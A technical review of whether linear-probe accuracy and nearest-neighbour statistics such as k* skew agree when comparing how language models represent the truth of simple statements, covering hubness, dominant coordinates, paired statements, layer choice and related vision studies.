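In high-dimensional data, distances between points tend to bunch around a single value. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20. When all of a point's neighbours are almost equally far away, a little noise can reorder them. A point slightly closer than most to the centre of the data becomes a hub, which is a near neighbour of a great many other points.

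Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models of roughly seven billion parameters. They represented each of 50,000 short text fragments by the hidden state of its last token at the final layer, and listed its ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, so a fragment appears in ten lists on average. With fragments from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, one fragment appeared in 2,723 lists in Mistral-7B, while no fragment appeared in more than 220 in OLMo-7B. The hubs mostly turned up among fragments with unrelated meanings.

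A hub can change k* far more than it changes purity, because a single neighbour determines k*. Suppose the 99 nearest neighbours of a false statement are all false, and then a hub that is a true statement becomes the third nearest. Purity at k = 10 falls from 1 to 0.9, but k* falls from 100 to 3. A hub lowers k* only for examples of the other class, so it can also make two classes in the same model look different.

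Hubs are much stronger in some model families than in others, so they could make k* skew differ between two models whose classes are otherwise arranged alike. It is unclear how often this happens with truth datasets, because short statements built on one template may behave differently from random fragments, and probing studies often use middle layers. Hubs develop during training, so high dimensionality can't fully explain them. Nielsen and colleagues, who count a fragment as a hub if it appears in at least 100 lists, found no hubs in the Pythia checkpoint from training step 512 and 484 in the one from step 64,000.

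Researchers can check for distortion from hubs by counting how many neighbour lists each statement appears in, removing the most frequent statements, and recomputing k*. Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness-reduction methods for this kind of comparison. One of them, local scaling, divides the distance between two points by how far each typically is from its own neighbours, so a point that is close to everything appears in fewer neighbour lists. Scaling all hidden states to the same length is less dependable. On the Pile fragments, it cut the number of hubs in Pythia from 404 to 156 but left OLMo's at 41.

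### A few very large coordinates

The stretched Gaussian example showed that nuisance coordinates with a large scale can determine which points are neighbors. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports coordinates like this in four older language models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). In each model, between one and five of the 768 coordinates in a hidden state often dominated the similarity between words.

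To measure this for Euclidean distance, they removed the coordinates with the highest variance and tested how well distances computed from the rest predicted the original ones. At layer 9 of GPT-2, distances over the 765 coordinates left after removing three explained 0.2% of the variance in the original distances. At BERT's last layer, distances without the top coordinate still explained 99%. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model and the layer, which complicates comparisons between models.

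These coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet at the final layer, so a neighbourhood statistic may measure something the model hardly uses. The effect could be smaller on a truth dataset if every statement ends in a full stop and each hidden state comes from that token. A coordinate that responds to full stops may then be nearly constant, and a constant adds nothing to Euclidean distance.

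As a control, Shukla computed k* with four distance measures and found the same labels under all of them. One was Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. But a coordinate that dominates Euclidean distance will also dominate Chebyshev distance, and the two will then agree because of the distortion, so the control can't rule out a dominant coordinate.

A better check is to remove the few coordinates with the highest variance and recompute k*. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In their tests, this brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements in almost every layer. Shukla's code has an option to standardise, but it is off by default.

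Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. It multiplies each hidden state by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which turns ordinary distance into the Mahalanobis distance of the previous section. But if there are fewer statements than dimensions, whitening the data with its own covariance places all the statements the same distance apart, which makes the neighbour ranks meaningless. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the covariance from a larger set of other text, or by first reducing the hidden states to far fewer dimensions than there are statements.

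### Statements with an opposite twin

Many truth datasets contain pairs of near-identical statements with opposite labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced several widely used sets, including cities, which uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each city appears in one true and one false statement that differ only in the country.

The larger_than set also gives each true statement a false twin. It uses the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that aren't multiples of ten, which make 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. It includes both "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and the false reverse. In the Spanish–English translation set, half of the Spanish words appear with a correct translation and the other half with a random wrong one, so no word appears with both.

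An example whose nearest neighbour is its twin has k* = 1, however well the classes otherwise separate, as in the six-point model B. If a share q of a class has k* = 1 because of twins, and all the other examples have the highest possible value, the skew is (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)). It is −0.87 at q = 0.3, which makes the class Clustered, and +0.87 at q = 0.7, which makes it Fractured. Two models could receive opposite labels because twins lie somewhat closer together in one of them.

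Whether twins are neighbours depends on which token the hidden state is taken from. Marks and Tegmark mostly used the full stop at the end of the statement, where true and false statements separated clearly in the larger models. When they used the last word instead, statements sometimes clustered by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The twins in the cities set end in different countries, so they would usually be in different clusters.

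Word clusters can also distort k*. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so about half of the statements ending in "China" are true. If truth has little influence on distances within the China cluster, k* behaves there as it does with random labels, and the skew approaches 2, even if a linear probe can recover truth.

These details matter for Shukla's main test set, geo_num, which combines sets named cities and larger_than. If geo_num keeps both members of each pair, twins can lower k* across the whole set. Combining the two sets could also split each class by topic. If statements about cities and statements about numbers occupy separate regions, a true statement about a city will be closer to some false statement about a city than to any true statement about numbers. Its k*/n then can't exceed the share of true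 statements that are about cities, and a "Clustered" class would consist of at least two clusters. Computing k* separately for each topic would show whether this happens.

To check whether twins distort k*, researchers can leave each example's twin out of its neighbour list, or keep one random member of every pair, and recompute k*. The shuffled baseline also needs to change. Ordinary shuffling gives many twins the same label, which breaks up the pattern that lowers k* in the real data. Swapping the two labels within randomly chosen pairs keeps twins' labels opposite and gives a fairer chance level. If the twin were always the nearest neighbour, k* would be 1 for every example with either the swapped or the true labels, so it would contain no information about truth.

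## What did the comparison of Qwen, Mistral, Phi and OLMo models find?

Shukla found that linear probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in eight language models, although the k* skew of the same statements ranged from −0.51 to +1.29 across the models. This is the most direct evidence so far that models with similar probe scores can arrange the examples of a concept differently.

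The evidence has not been peer reviewed. Shukla published a summary with tables, figures and some code on a personal website and promised a preprint "soon", but no paper seems to have appeared as of October 2026. Shukla is withholding the detailed results and the code for the language-model experiments until the paper comes out, so other researchers can't yet rerun the study. They could attempt an independent replication, because the models and the original datasets are public.

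### The models and the statements

The study began with seven models: four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). Shukla later added Qwen2.5-14B in an extension that the site describes as pre-registered.

There are three "truth concepts", each a collection of true and false statements. Their names match datasets that Marks and Tegmark used:

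- geo_num combines cities with larger_than, the comparisons of two numbers.
- entity combines claims about companies with sp_en_trans, the Spanish–English translations.
- neg_cities contains the statements from cities with the word "not" inserted.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) lists 1,496 statements for the full cities dataset, 1,980 for larger_than and 354 for sp_en_trans. Shukla doesn't give a sample size but probably used far fewer. The site gives a chance level of 0.025 for neighbour overlap, which implies about 400 statements with ten neighbours. The widths of the confidence intervals for skew also suggest roughly 200 statements per class. With 400 statements, one error changes a probe's accuracy by 0.25 percentage points.

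A probe could separate these statements using a property other than truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. It was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for sp_en_trans, so a probe could do well on either by detecting plausible text. Probes on two models could therefore have the same accuracy even if one relied on truth and the other on plausibility. For neg_cities the correlation was −0.63, because false statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France" end with the country to which the model gives high probability. A probe trained only on neg_cities could still use plausibility by classifying the less plausible statements as true.

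### Accuracy and skew on geo_num

Shukla trained probes at each layer and reported k* at the layer where a model's probe was most accurate. These are the results for geo_num:

| Model | Probe accuracy | k* skew | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.972 | +1.04 | +0.78 to +1.32 | Fractured |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.997 | +0.38 | +0.14 to +0.59 | Overlapped |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.993 | +0.17 | −0.02 to +0.37 | Overlapped |
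| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | −0.51 | −0.81 to −0.22 | Clustered |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.998 | −0.08 | −0.26 to +0.10 | Overlapped |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.997 | +0.29 | +0.10 to +0.50 | Overlapped |
| Mistral-7B | 0.995 | +0.46 | not given | Overlapped |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.982 | +1.29 | +0.97 to +1.63 | Fractured |

Several of the labels are uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B is the only Clustered model, but it is just 0.01 from the Overlapped band, and its interval extends well into that band. Qwen2.5-1.5B's interval crosses the boundary with Fractured, and Phi-3-mini's touches it. Mistral-7B has no interval, but one as wide as Phi-3-mini's would also cross it. Shukla acknowledges the problem and treats the ordering of the models, rather than any single label, as the robust result.

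OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the extremes, are 1.80 apart, which is much larger than the sampling error. Their intervals are far apart, though they leave out some of the uncertainty, as explained earlier. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are too close together to rank.

It is also unclear which class the numbers describe, because the code calculates separate skews for true and false statements but the table has only one number per model.

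Shukla attributes the differences to both model family and scale. The two are hard to separate because the comparison includes only one model each from Mistral, Phi and OLMo. Skew varies by 1.55 within Qwen alone, almost as much as the 1.80 between families, and Qwen2.5-0.5B is much closer to OLMo-2-7B than to Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing only the three models with about 7 billion parameters removes most of the difference in size, and their skews are −0.51, +0.46 and +1.29. But we can't tell from one OLMo model whether others would also have a high skew.

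### How well matched are the accuracies?

Models with lower accuracy tend to have higher skew. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between accuracy and skew is −0.83. Fewer than one in twenty random orderings would give a correlation this strong, but five of the models come from one family, so they aren't independent. Without the two least accurate models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-2-7B, the correlation is −0.64, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only six models.

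The correlation matters because Shukla presents the skews as differing at matched accuracy, without stating a margin for what counts as matched. The probe error rate is 1.8% for OLMo-2-7B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. If there were 400 statements, that would be about seven errors against none. Two equally reliable probes would produce a split that uneven only about 1.6% of the time. So the two models with the most different neighbourhoods probably also differ in how well a probe can read truth from them.

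Models with accuracies this close to 100% can also differ greatly in how far apart their classes are. For two Gaussian classes, the formula given earlier converts accuracy into the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations along the probe's best direction. An accuracy of 0.982 corresponds to 4.2 standard deviations and 0.997 to 5.5. Real hidden states aren't exactly Gaussian, but the calculation shows that a gap of 1.5 percentage points isn't necessarily small. True and false statements may simply be closer together in OLMo-2-7B, which would both lower the accuracy and raise the skew.

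Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are a better pair to support the claim that skew can differ at nearly equal accuracy. Their accuracies are 0.997 and 1.000, a difference of about one statement in 400, but their skews are +0.29 and −0.51, with intervals that don't overlap. Within Qwen, the 1.5B and 14B models differ by 0.001 in accuracy and 0.46 in skew, and their skew intervals don't overlap either. Both differences in skew are much smaller than the 1.80 between OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A stricter test would use harder statements, on which probes score around 85%, so that differences in separation would show up in the accuracies.

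### The order changes with the concept

Shukla also computed k* skew for the other two concepts in the Qwen models:

| Concept | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geo_num | +1.04 | +0.38 | +0.17 | −0.51 | −0.08 |
| entity | +2.62 | +0.99 | +1.00 | +1.27 | +0.69 |
| neg_cities | +1.19 | +0.17 | −0.48 | +0.08 | −3.31 |

No model has the same type of geometry for truth on every dataset. Qwen2.5-7B is Clustered on geo_num, Fractured on entity and Overlapped on neg_cities. In Qwen2.5-14B, the skew differs by 4.00 between entity and neg_cities, more than twice the largest difference between model families on geo_num.

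The ranking of the models also changes from concept to concept. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower skew than Qwen2.5-3B on geo_num but a higher one on the other two concepts. From 7B to 14B, the skew rises on geo_num and falls steeply on neg_cities. The rise depends partly on the choice of layer, which is discussed in the next section. A claim such as "Qwen clusters truth more tightly than OLMo" therefore applies to geo_num and may not hold for other statements. The tables give probe accuracies only for geo_num, so we can't check how closely the models' accuracies match on the other two concepts.

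The smallest model's skew on entity is +2.62, higher than the value of about 1.9 expected from random labels at this sample size. One possible explanation is that true and false claims about the same company are each other's nearest neighbours, so most examples have the lowest possible k*. Another is that most of the class is thoroughly mixed but a small group of statements forms a pure pocket with high k* values, which would lengthen the tail. The mean of k*/n would help distinguish these explanations. Shukla's code computes it, but the tables don't include it.

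Entity may have a higher skew than geo_num in every model because its statements are more varied. Marks and Tegmark count the company claims as uncurated data, some of which is ambiguous or malformed, whereas cities and larger_than each follow one fixed template.

Their plots also suggest why skew might fall as models grow. In LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, the true comparisons separated from the false ones. If small Qwen models also group comparisons by their number words, the nearest neighbours of a true comparison will include many false ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation with k*.

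### Which alternative explanations do the controls rule out?

Shuffling the labels shows that the probes aren't just fitting noise. When Shukla did this 200 times on Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy fell from 0.975 to an average of 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The reported p-value, below 0.001, can't come from counting shuffles, because 200 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.005. The conclusion still holds, because the real accuracy is 17 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

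Researchers often compress a large model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which could conceivably disturb its neighbourhoods. Another control tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, where the skew was −0.516 at 16 bits and −0.506 at 4 bits. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as those between the families, although a slightly bigger shift would have changed this model's label.

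Shukla lists two further controls, one for statement length and one using models with random weights, but gives no results for either. The random-weight control would be especially useful because an untrained network's hidden states still reflect which words a statement contains. Their skew would show how much of the arrangement comes from the words alone.

Shukla also measured neighbour overlap for the 21 pairs of the original seven models. The overlap was between 0.35 and 0.48, compared with 0.025 by chance, so two models typically shared about four of an example's ten nearest neighbours. Much of how the examples are arranged is therefore similar across the models, even where their skews differ.

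That chance level is probably too low, because the overlap ignores labels and geo_num mixes two topics. If every model only separated statements about cities from statements about numbers, chance would roughly double to 0.05. Statements that mention the same country or number are also likely to be neighbours in any model. An overlap of 0.4 could therefore mostly reflect shared words, and it isn't evidence that the models represent truth similarly. Shuffling the pairing of statements within each topic, or within groups that share a word, would give a more informative baseline.

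Pairs of models that differed more in skew had lower overlap, with a correlation of −0.67. The difference in skew therefore seems to reflect a difference in which statements are close together, rather than a quirk of the statistic. This is why Shukla calls the dissociation between skew and overlap "partial".

### Can a probe trained on one model work on another?

If two models encode truth along corresponding directions, a probe trained on one should work on the other's hidden states once a map has translated them. Shukla tested this with two kinds of map.

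A general linear map, fitted with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), gave an average accuracy of 0.996. The difference in k* skew between two models didn't predict how well the probe transferred. The correlation between skew difference and transfer was +0.19 (p = 0.51, Mantel test). This test shuffles whole models rather than pairs because pairs that share a model aren't independent.

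Shukla concludes that a linear map can recover the truth direction regardless of local geometry. The algebra of invertible maps in the second section makes this plausible. But the transfer scores average 0.996, which leaves almost no variation for the skew difference to explain, so the lack of correlation between the two is weak evidence. With probably only about 400 statements, the map may also overfit, and the site doesn't specify whether the transfer scores come from statements not used to fit it.

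Rigid alignment did slightly worse, with an average of 0.970 and a worst case of 0.82. It can't stretch one direction relative to another, so the drop might mean that the scale of truth relative to other properties differs between models. The drop could also come from an earlier step, in which Shukla reduced each model's hidden states to their 64 directions of greatest variance. If a model's hidden states vary little with truth, this step could discard part of the truth signal before alignment. Scoring ordinary probes on the reduced hidden states would show how much accuracy the reduction loses.

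With the rigid map, pairs that differed more in skew transferred worse. The correlation was −0.34, with a Mantel p-value of 0.029, but the rank correlation was close to zero, so a few extreme pairs account for the association. Six of the eight worst pairs had Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, as the target. If the test covered the original seven models, these six are all the pairs with that target. Transfer to this model may be poor for reasons unrelated to local geometry. Shukla reports the result as negative.

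### Transfer between languages

The study also compared eight languages within each model: English, Spanish, German, French, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Shukla trained a probe on statements in one language and tested it on the others. Average accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.89 as the models grew. Again, the k* gap between two languages didn't predict transfer, with a correlation of +0.05. The difference in the statements' token counts predicted it better, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.68 in every model.

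Shukla introduced the Geometric Reliability Coefficient (GRC) to measure whether local geometry is stable across languages. It is the rank correlation between the k* values of the same statements in two languages, averaged over all language pairs. The GRC fell from 0.267 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-7B, so k* was less stable in larger Qwen models, even though they transferred better. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between GRC and transfer was −0.54, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

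A model can have a low GRC even if its geometry is stable. Suppose true and false statements form two compact, widely separated clusters in every language. All examples in a class then have the same k*. If the classes are also equally large, the rank correlation is undefined and the code sets it to 0, so the GRC is 0 even though the arrangement is identical in every language. A milder version of this could explain the low GRC of Qwen2.5-7B. Across the seven models in the main table that have a GRC, its rank correlation with k* skew is 0.86, so models with lower skew tend to have a lower GRC.

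### Neighbours and boundaries in eight dimensions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared linear probes with nearest-neighbour classifiers on hidden states reduced to eight dimensions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with a correct and an incorrect answer. They did the reduction with partial least squares, which uses the labels to find directions that vary with correctness.

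The comparison scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. In eight of nine models, the nearest-neighbour score was within 0.02 of the linear probe's. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the scores were 0.883 and 0.890, respectively.

Some of Cho and colleagues' geometric classifiers differed from the linear probe by more than 0.02, although they claim that all of them came within that margin in all nine models. For Gemma-2B, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.817 and the linear probe 0.846, a difference of 0.029. A classifier based on the convex hull of each class (the smallest convex region containing its examples) scored 0.022 to 0.051 below the linear probe in every model. These exceptions are modest, and the one for Gemma-2B is only slightly larger than the typical variation between test folds.

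The near-agreement fits the earlier example of stretched Gaussian classes, where nuisance directions determined the neighbours. Once the labels have selected eight relevant directions, classifying an example by its neighbours gives almost the same result as classifying it by its side of the boundary. If Shukla's models are similar, most of their differences in skew could come from directions the probe ignores, and those differences should shrink when k* is computed in a subspace selected this way. The labels used to select the subspace would have to come from other statements, because otherwise the selection itself would increase the separation between the classes.

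Cho and colleagues also found little sign that classes are split into fragments within this subspace. In Qwen2-7B, describing each class by two cluster centres instead of one lowered the AUC by 2.7 percentage points, and using three lowered it by 1.6. This doesn't contradict the Fractured labels, because the models, questions and space are different, and k* skew can also be high when classes are mixed rather than split.

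Their probes transferred much less well than Shukla's. A GPT-2 probe applied to GPT-2-Medium had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium, and transfer in the other direction was at chance. Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.48. But they only projected the models to a common number of dimensions, apparently without fitting a map to paired hidden states. A probe should usually fail then, because coordinates don't correspond between models. Shukla's high scores therefore depend on the fitted map.

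A probe can also fail on a different dataset within the same model. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets, where the average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Probes trained on those other sets did much better, so the models represented correctness there too, but along different directions. Two models with equal probe accuracy on one set of statements may therefore be matched only on that set.

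### Equivalent probes in vision models

A study of image encoders provides a much better test of whether probe scores match. Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes to predict the joint angles of hands in photographs, training on 6,400 images and testing on 1,600. Five encoders had R² scores (the share of the variation in the angles that the probe explains) between 0.547 and 0.559.

Shkolnikov set a margin of 0.03 and applied an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. All ten pairs of encoders passed. An ordinary significance test can't establish a match, because it may miss a difference when the sample is small. The scores are also far from 1, so they can't match just because they are near the maximum, as may be the case for Shukla's models.

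The hidden states of the five encoders were much less alike than their scores. Shkolnikov measured the similarity of the hidden states with linear CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities between images in two models and equals 1 when the hidden states agree up to rotation, shift and scale. CKA ranged from 0.41 to 0.74 over the ten pairs. The least similar pair, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, differed in R² by only 0.008. DINOv2, which isn't one of the five, had a CKA of 0.88 with DINOv3, but their scores differed by 0.033.

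Across 28 pairs of eight encoders, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in R² was 0.03. Shkolnikov notes that a test with so few pairs could have missed a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. CKA also summarises all the similarities at once, so it can't be used to tell whether the encoders differ in their nearest neighbours. Joint angles are continuous, so the images have no classes whose purity or k* could be compared.

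Shkolnikov explains the result partly by dimensionality. The probe predicts five numbers from 1,024, so many different arrangements of the images could support equally good predictions. The match was also specific to hands. When the same kind of probe predicted head orientation, its R² was 0.607 for DINOv3 and 0.455 for SigLIP 2.

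## How much does the choice of layer change the comparison?

The choice of layer can change a model's k* skew by nearly as much as switching to another model. In Shukla's study, Qwen2.5-14B had a skew of −0.08 at the layer where its probe was most accurate, but −0.84 at a layer 60% of the way through the network. That 0.76 difference is close to the 0.80 difference between Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the pair that best supported the claim that skew can differ at matched accuracy.

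### Four ways to choose a layer

Models differ in depth, so comparing them at the same layer number makes little sense. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) lists 24 layers for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 for the 1.5B and 7B models, 36 for the 3B and 48 for the 14B. Layer 20 is near the end of the 0.5B model but less than halfway through the 14B.

Researchers usually follow one of these rules instead:

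- Best-probe layer: use the layer where each model's probe scores highest.
- Same relative depth: use the same fraction of the way through every model, such as 0.6.
- Last layer: use the hidden state from which the model computes its output.
- Whole curve: compute the statistic at every layer and compare the curves.

Using each model's best-probe layer suits the question of whether a model represents a concept in decodable form at all, because it compares the models at their highest probe accuracy. But it may compare them at different stages of processing. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that probes on a multilingual set of text tasks did best at around 70% depth in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3, and it proposes 60% as a fixed depth for all of them. At 60%, a Qwen3 model is slightly before its best depth and a Llama3 model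 slightly past it, so the probe accuracies may match less well.

Comparing the two models at their last layer avoids having to choose a layer. However, the hidden states there feed directly into the prediction of the next token, so two statements may be neighbours because similar words are likely to follow them.

### Why the best-probe layer can be nearly arbitrary

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer at about 0.44 of each model's depth in advance, then checked the choice by probing at ten depths. Their models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probes had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. These are the AUCs at eight of the ten depths:

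| Relative depth | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

From a depth of 0.375 upwards, no model's AUC varies by more than 0.03. In Llama, the 95% interval for the best layer runs from 0.952 to 0.968, which includes the scores of four of the ten layers. The intervals aren't a strict test of whether layers differ. We score every layer on the same answers, so much of the sampling error cancels when we compare them. On the other hand, we calculate the intervals as if the answers were independent, although there are about seven per question.

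The choice of best layer wasn't just noise in this study. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the layer on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other, the choice changed only for sentiment in Llama, where layer 16 scored 0.002 higher than layer 14. But they had almost 3,000 held-out answers for truthfulness, and their scores were below the ceiling, so the choice may be less stable with less data or with scores near the ceiling.

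Chance matters much more when there are fewer statements and accuracy is near 100%. Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 99.5%, and a researcher tests each on the same 400 statements. Each layer makes two errors on average. If the layers' errors were independent, at least one layer would score 100% in about 76% of such tests, and two or more would tie at 100% in about 40%. Real layers share many of their errors, which makes the top score less inflated but ties more common. When layers tie, the software often picks the first one in the list.

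This could have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, whose probe accuracy on geo_num was 1.000. If several layers reached that score, the tie-breaking rule determined the layer at which Shukla measured the skew of −0.51. The site doesn't list that layer or how many others had the same accuracy.

Choosing the best layer also inflates the accuracy if the same data are used to choose the layer and to score it. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes what models represent about the characters in words, measures this effect with twelve evenly spaced layers per model. The highest accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 above the accuracy at a layer chosen on other data, depending on the task. A true accuracy of 0.995 can't be inflated by more than 0.005, but differences of that size separate most of Shukla's models. Preliminary runs for the character paper had tested every fourth layer, which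 gave deeper models more chances at a high score. Using twelve layers in every model removes that advantage.

Harder statements might give the accuracy curve a clearer peak. Wu and Wei found that the wording in many public safety datasets reveals the label, so probes score close to the maximum with only 32 labels. In their own truth set, each false statement differs from the true one only in its answer, which is correct for someone else. On this set, even a probe trained on all layers of Qwen2.5-72B with a million labels has an AUC of only about 0.944. Difficulty alone may not be enough to produce a clear peak, though, since Sadeghi and Becker's curves are fairly flat at around 0.96.

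A probe can also score about the same at two layers when the information it detects affects the output much more at one than at the other. Sadeghi and Becker added the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false answers to Llama's hidden states, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards true answers. The shift fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, while the probe's AUC only fell from 0.946 to 0.937. The researchers scaled the added vector separately at each layer, so the two shifts aren't strictly comparable, but a forty-fold drop is hard to attribute to that alone.

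### How k* skew changes with depth

The layer rule determines whether the Qwen models show a steady trend with size on geo_num. At the best-probe layers, the skew falls with size up to the 7B model, then rises from −0.51 to −0.08 in the 14B. At relative depth 0.6 (about layer 14 in the smallest model and layer 29 in the largest), it falls at every step, from +0.83 to −0.84. Qwen2.5-14B changes from Overlapped at its best-probe layer to Clustered at depth 0.6. Its skew at depth 0.6 is far outside the 95% interval for its best-probe layer (−0.26 to +0.10), so sampling error can't explain the change.

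Shukla calls the reversal a layer-selection effect. That is plausible, but a depth of 0.6 isn't necessarily more correct than the best-probe layer. Five unrelated values would fall in decreasing order only once in 120 times, so the trend at this depth is probably real if Shukla fixed the depth in advance. The pre-registration that could confirm that choice isn't public yet. The site also doesn't list probe accuracies at depth 0.6, so we don't know how closely the models' accuracies match there.

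The comparison between families has the same gap, because Shukla gives no skews at depth 0.6 for Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini or OLMo-2-7B. The difference of 1.80 between OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B could therefore be smaller or larger at matched depth. A plot on the site shows accuracy and skew at every layer of the original seven models. According to its caption, probes can decode truth over a wide range of depths while the type of geometry varies. Shukla therefore plans to report full depth curves and to order the models over "competent" layers, presumably those where the probe works well.

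One control suggests that the choice of layer hardly matters, at least for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the same label at 24 of 25 layers. (The 25th is probably the input embeddings, since the network has 24 layers.) But this is an easy test for a Fractured model, because completely mixed classes have a skew of about 1.9, so layers that don't yet separate true from false would also be labeled Fractured. The skew could also vary anywhere above 0.5 without changing the label. Qwen2.5-7B would have been a more informative choice because it is only 0.01 from the Overlapped band.

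### Do layers at the same relative depth correspond?

Comparing models at the same relative depth makes sense only if they process text in similar stages. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested whether they do, using 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts and took the hidden state of the last token at every layer. For every pair of layers from two models, they computed neighbour overlap using each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance.

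They claim that layers at different depths within a model tend to give a text different nearest neighbours, while layers at corresponding depths in different models tend to give it similar ones. For one text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

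For every pair of models, overlap was higher on average between layers at corresponding depths than between other layers, and a bootstrap test that allowed for similarity between adjacent layers gave p-values below 0.005. Middle layers agreed across models about as well as early and late ones.

Two models compared at different relative depths may have different neighbours only because the depths differ. Choosing the layer with the best probe accuracy in each model makes such mismatches likely, especially when accuracy is flat and the best layer could be almost anywhere in the upper half of the network.

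But relative depth is only an approximate guide. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the way through the network and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is 48%, yet these layers agreed well on the climbing text. The correspondence is even looser between models of very different sizes. Wolfram and Schein observe that the first 15 to 20 layers usually match almost one to one, while smaller models compress the middle layers of larger ones. If the early layers matched exactly one to one, layer 15 of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, would match layer 15 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, at depths of 47% and 19%. The real mismatch is probably smaller, because they also report that the most similar layers are never far from the same relative depth. Still, Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and the 7B model has only 28, so depth 0.6 may not be quite the same stage in both.

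The correspondence also depends on the texts. With random strings of 100 characters, models still shared neighbours, but no longer at matching depths. Early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed between models. Short statements built on one template are unlike both web text and random strings, and the 24 models include no Qwen or OLMo models. Researchers can check whether the correspondence holds for their own statements and models by computing neighbour overlap between all pairs of layers, but reporting only the highest of these many scores inflates the similarity.

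### Neighbourhoods can change after the probe levels off

The clearest direct comparison of probes and local structure across layers comes from image networks. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, using 90,000 images from 300 categories. He also searched each layer for density peaks, regions where images crowd together, and clustered the images by assigning each one to a peak. The adjusted Rand index measures how well these clusters agree with the labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

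In ResNet-152, the accuracy of a probe for animals versus objects stopped improving around layer 124 and stayed level through to the output, but the clusters kept changing. At layer 124 they partly reflected the division into animals and objects, and they later split into smaller clusters for individual categories. The index for the 300 categories rose from 0.02 to 0.4 between layers 145 and 151, where neighbour purity also rose steeply.

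The probe levelled off this early because the question was easy. A probe for all 300 categories improved almost linearly with depth and reached its highest accuracy only at the end of the network. The choice of layer is therefore most likely to matter for broad concepts that a probe can decode long before their examples reach their final arrangement. The truth of simple statements may be one such concept.

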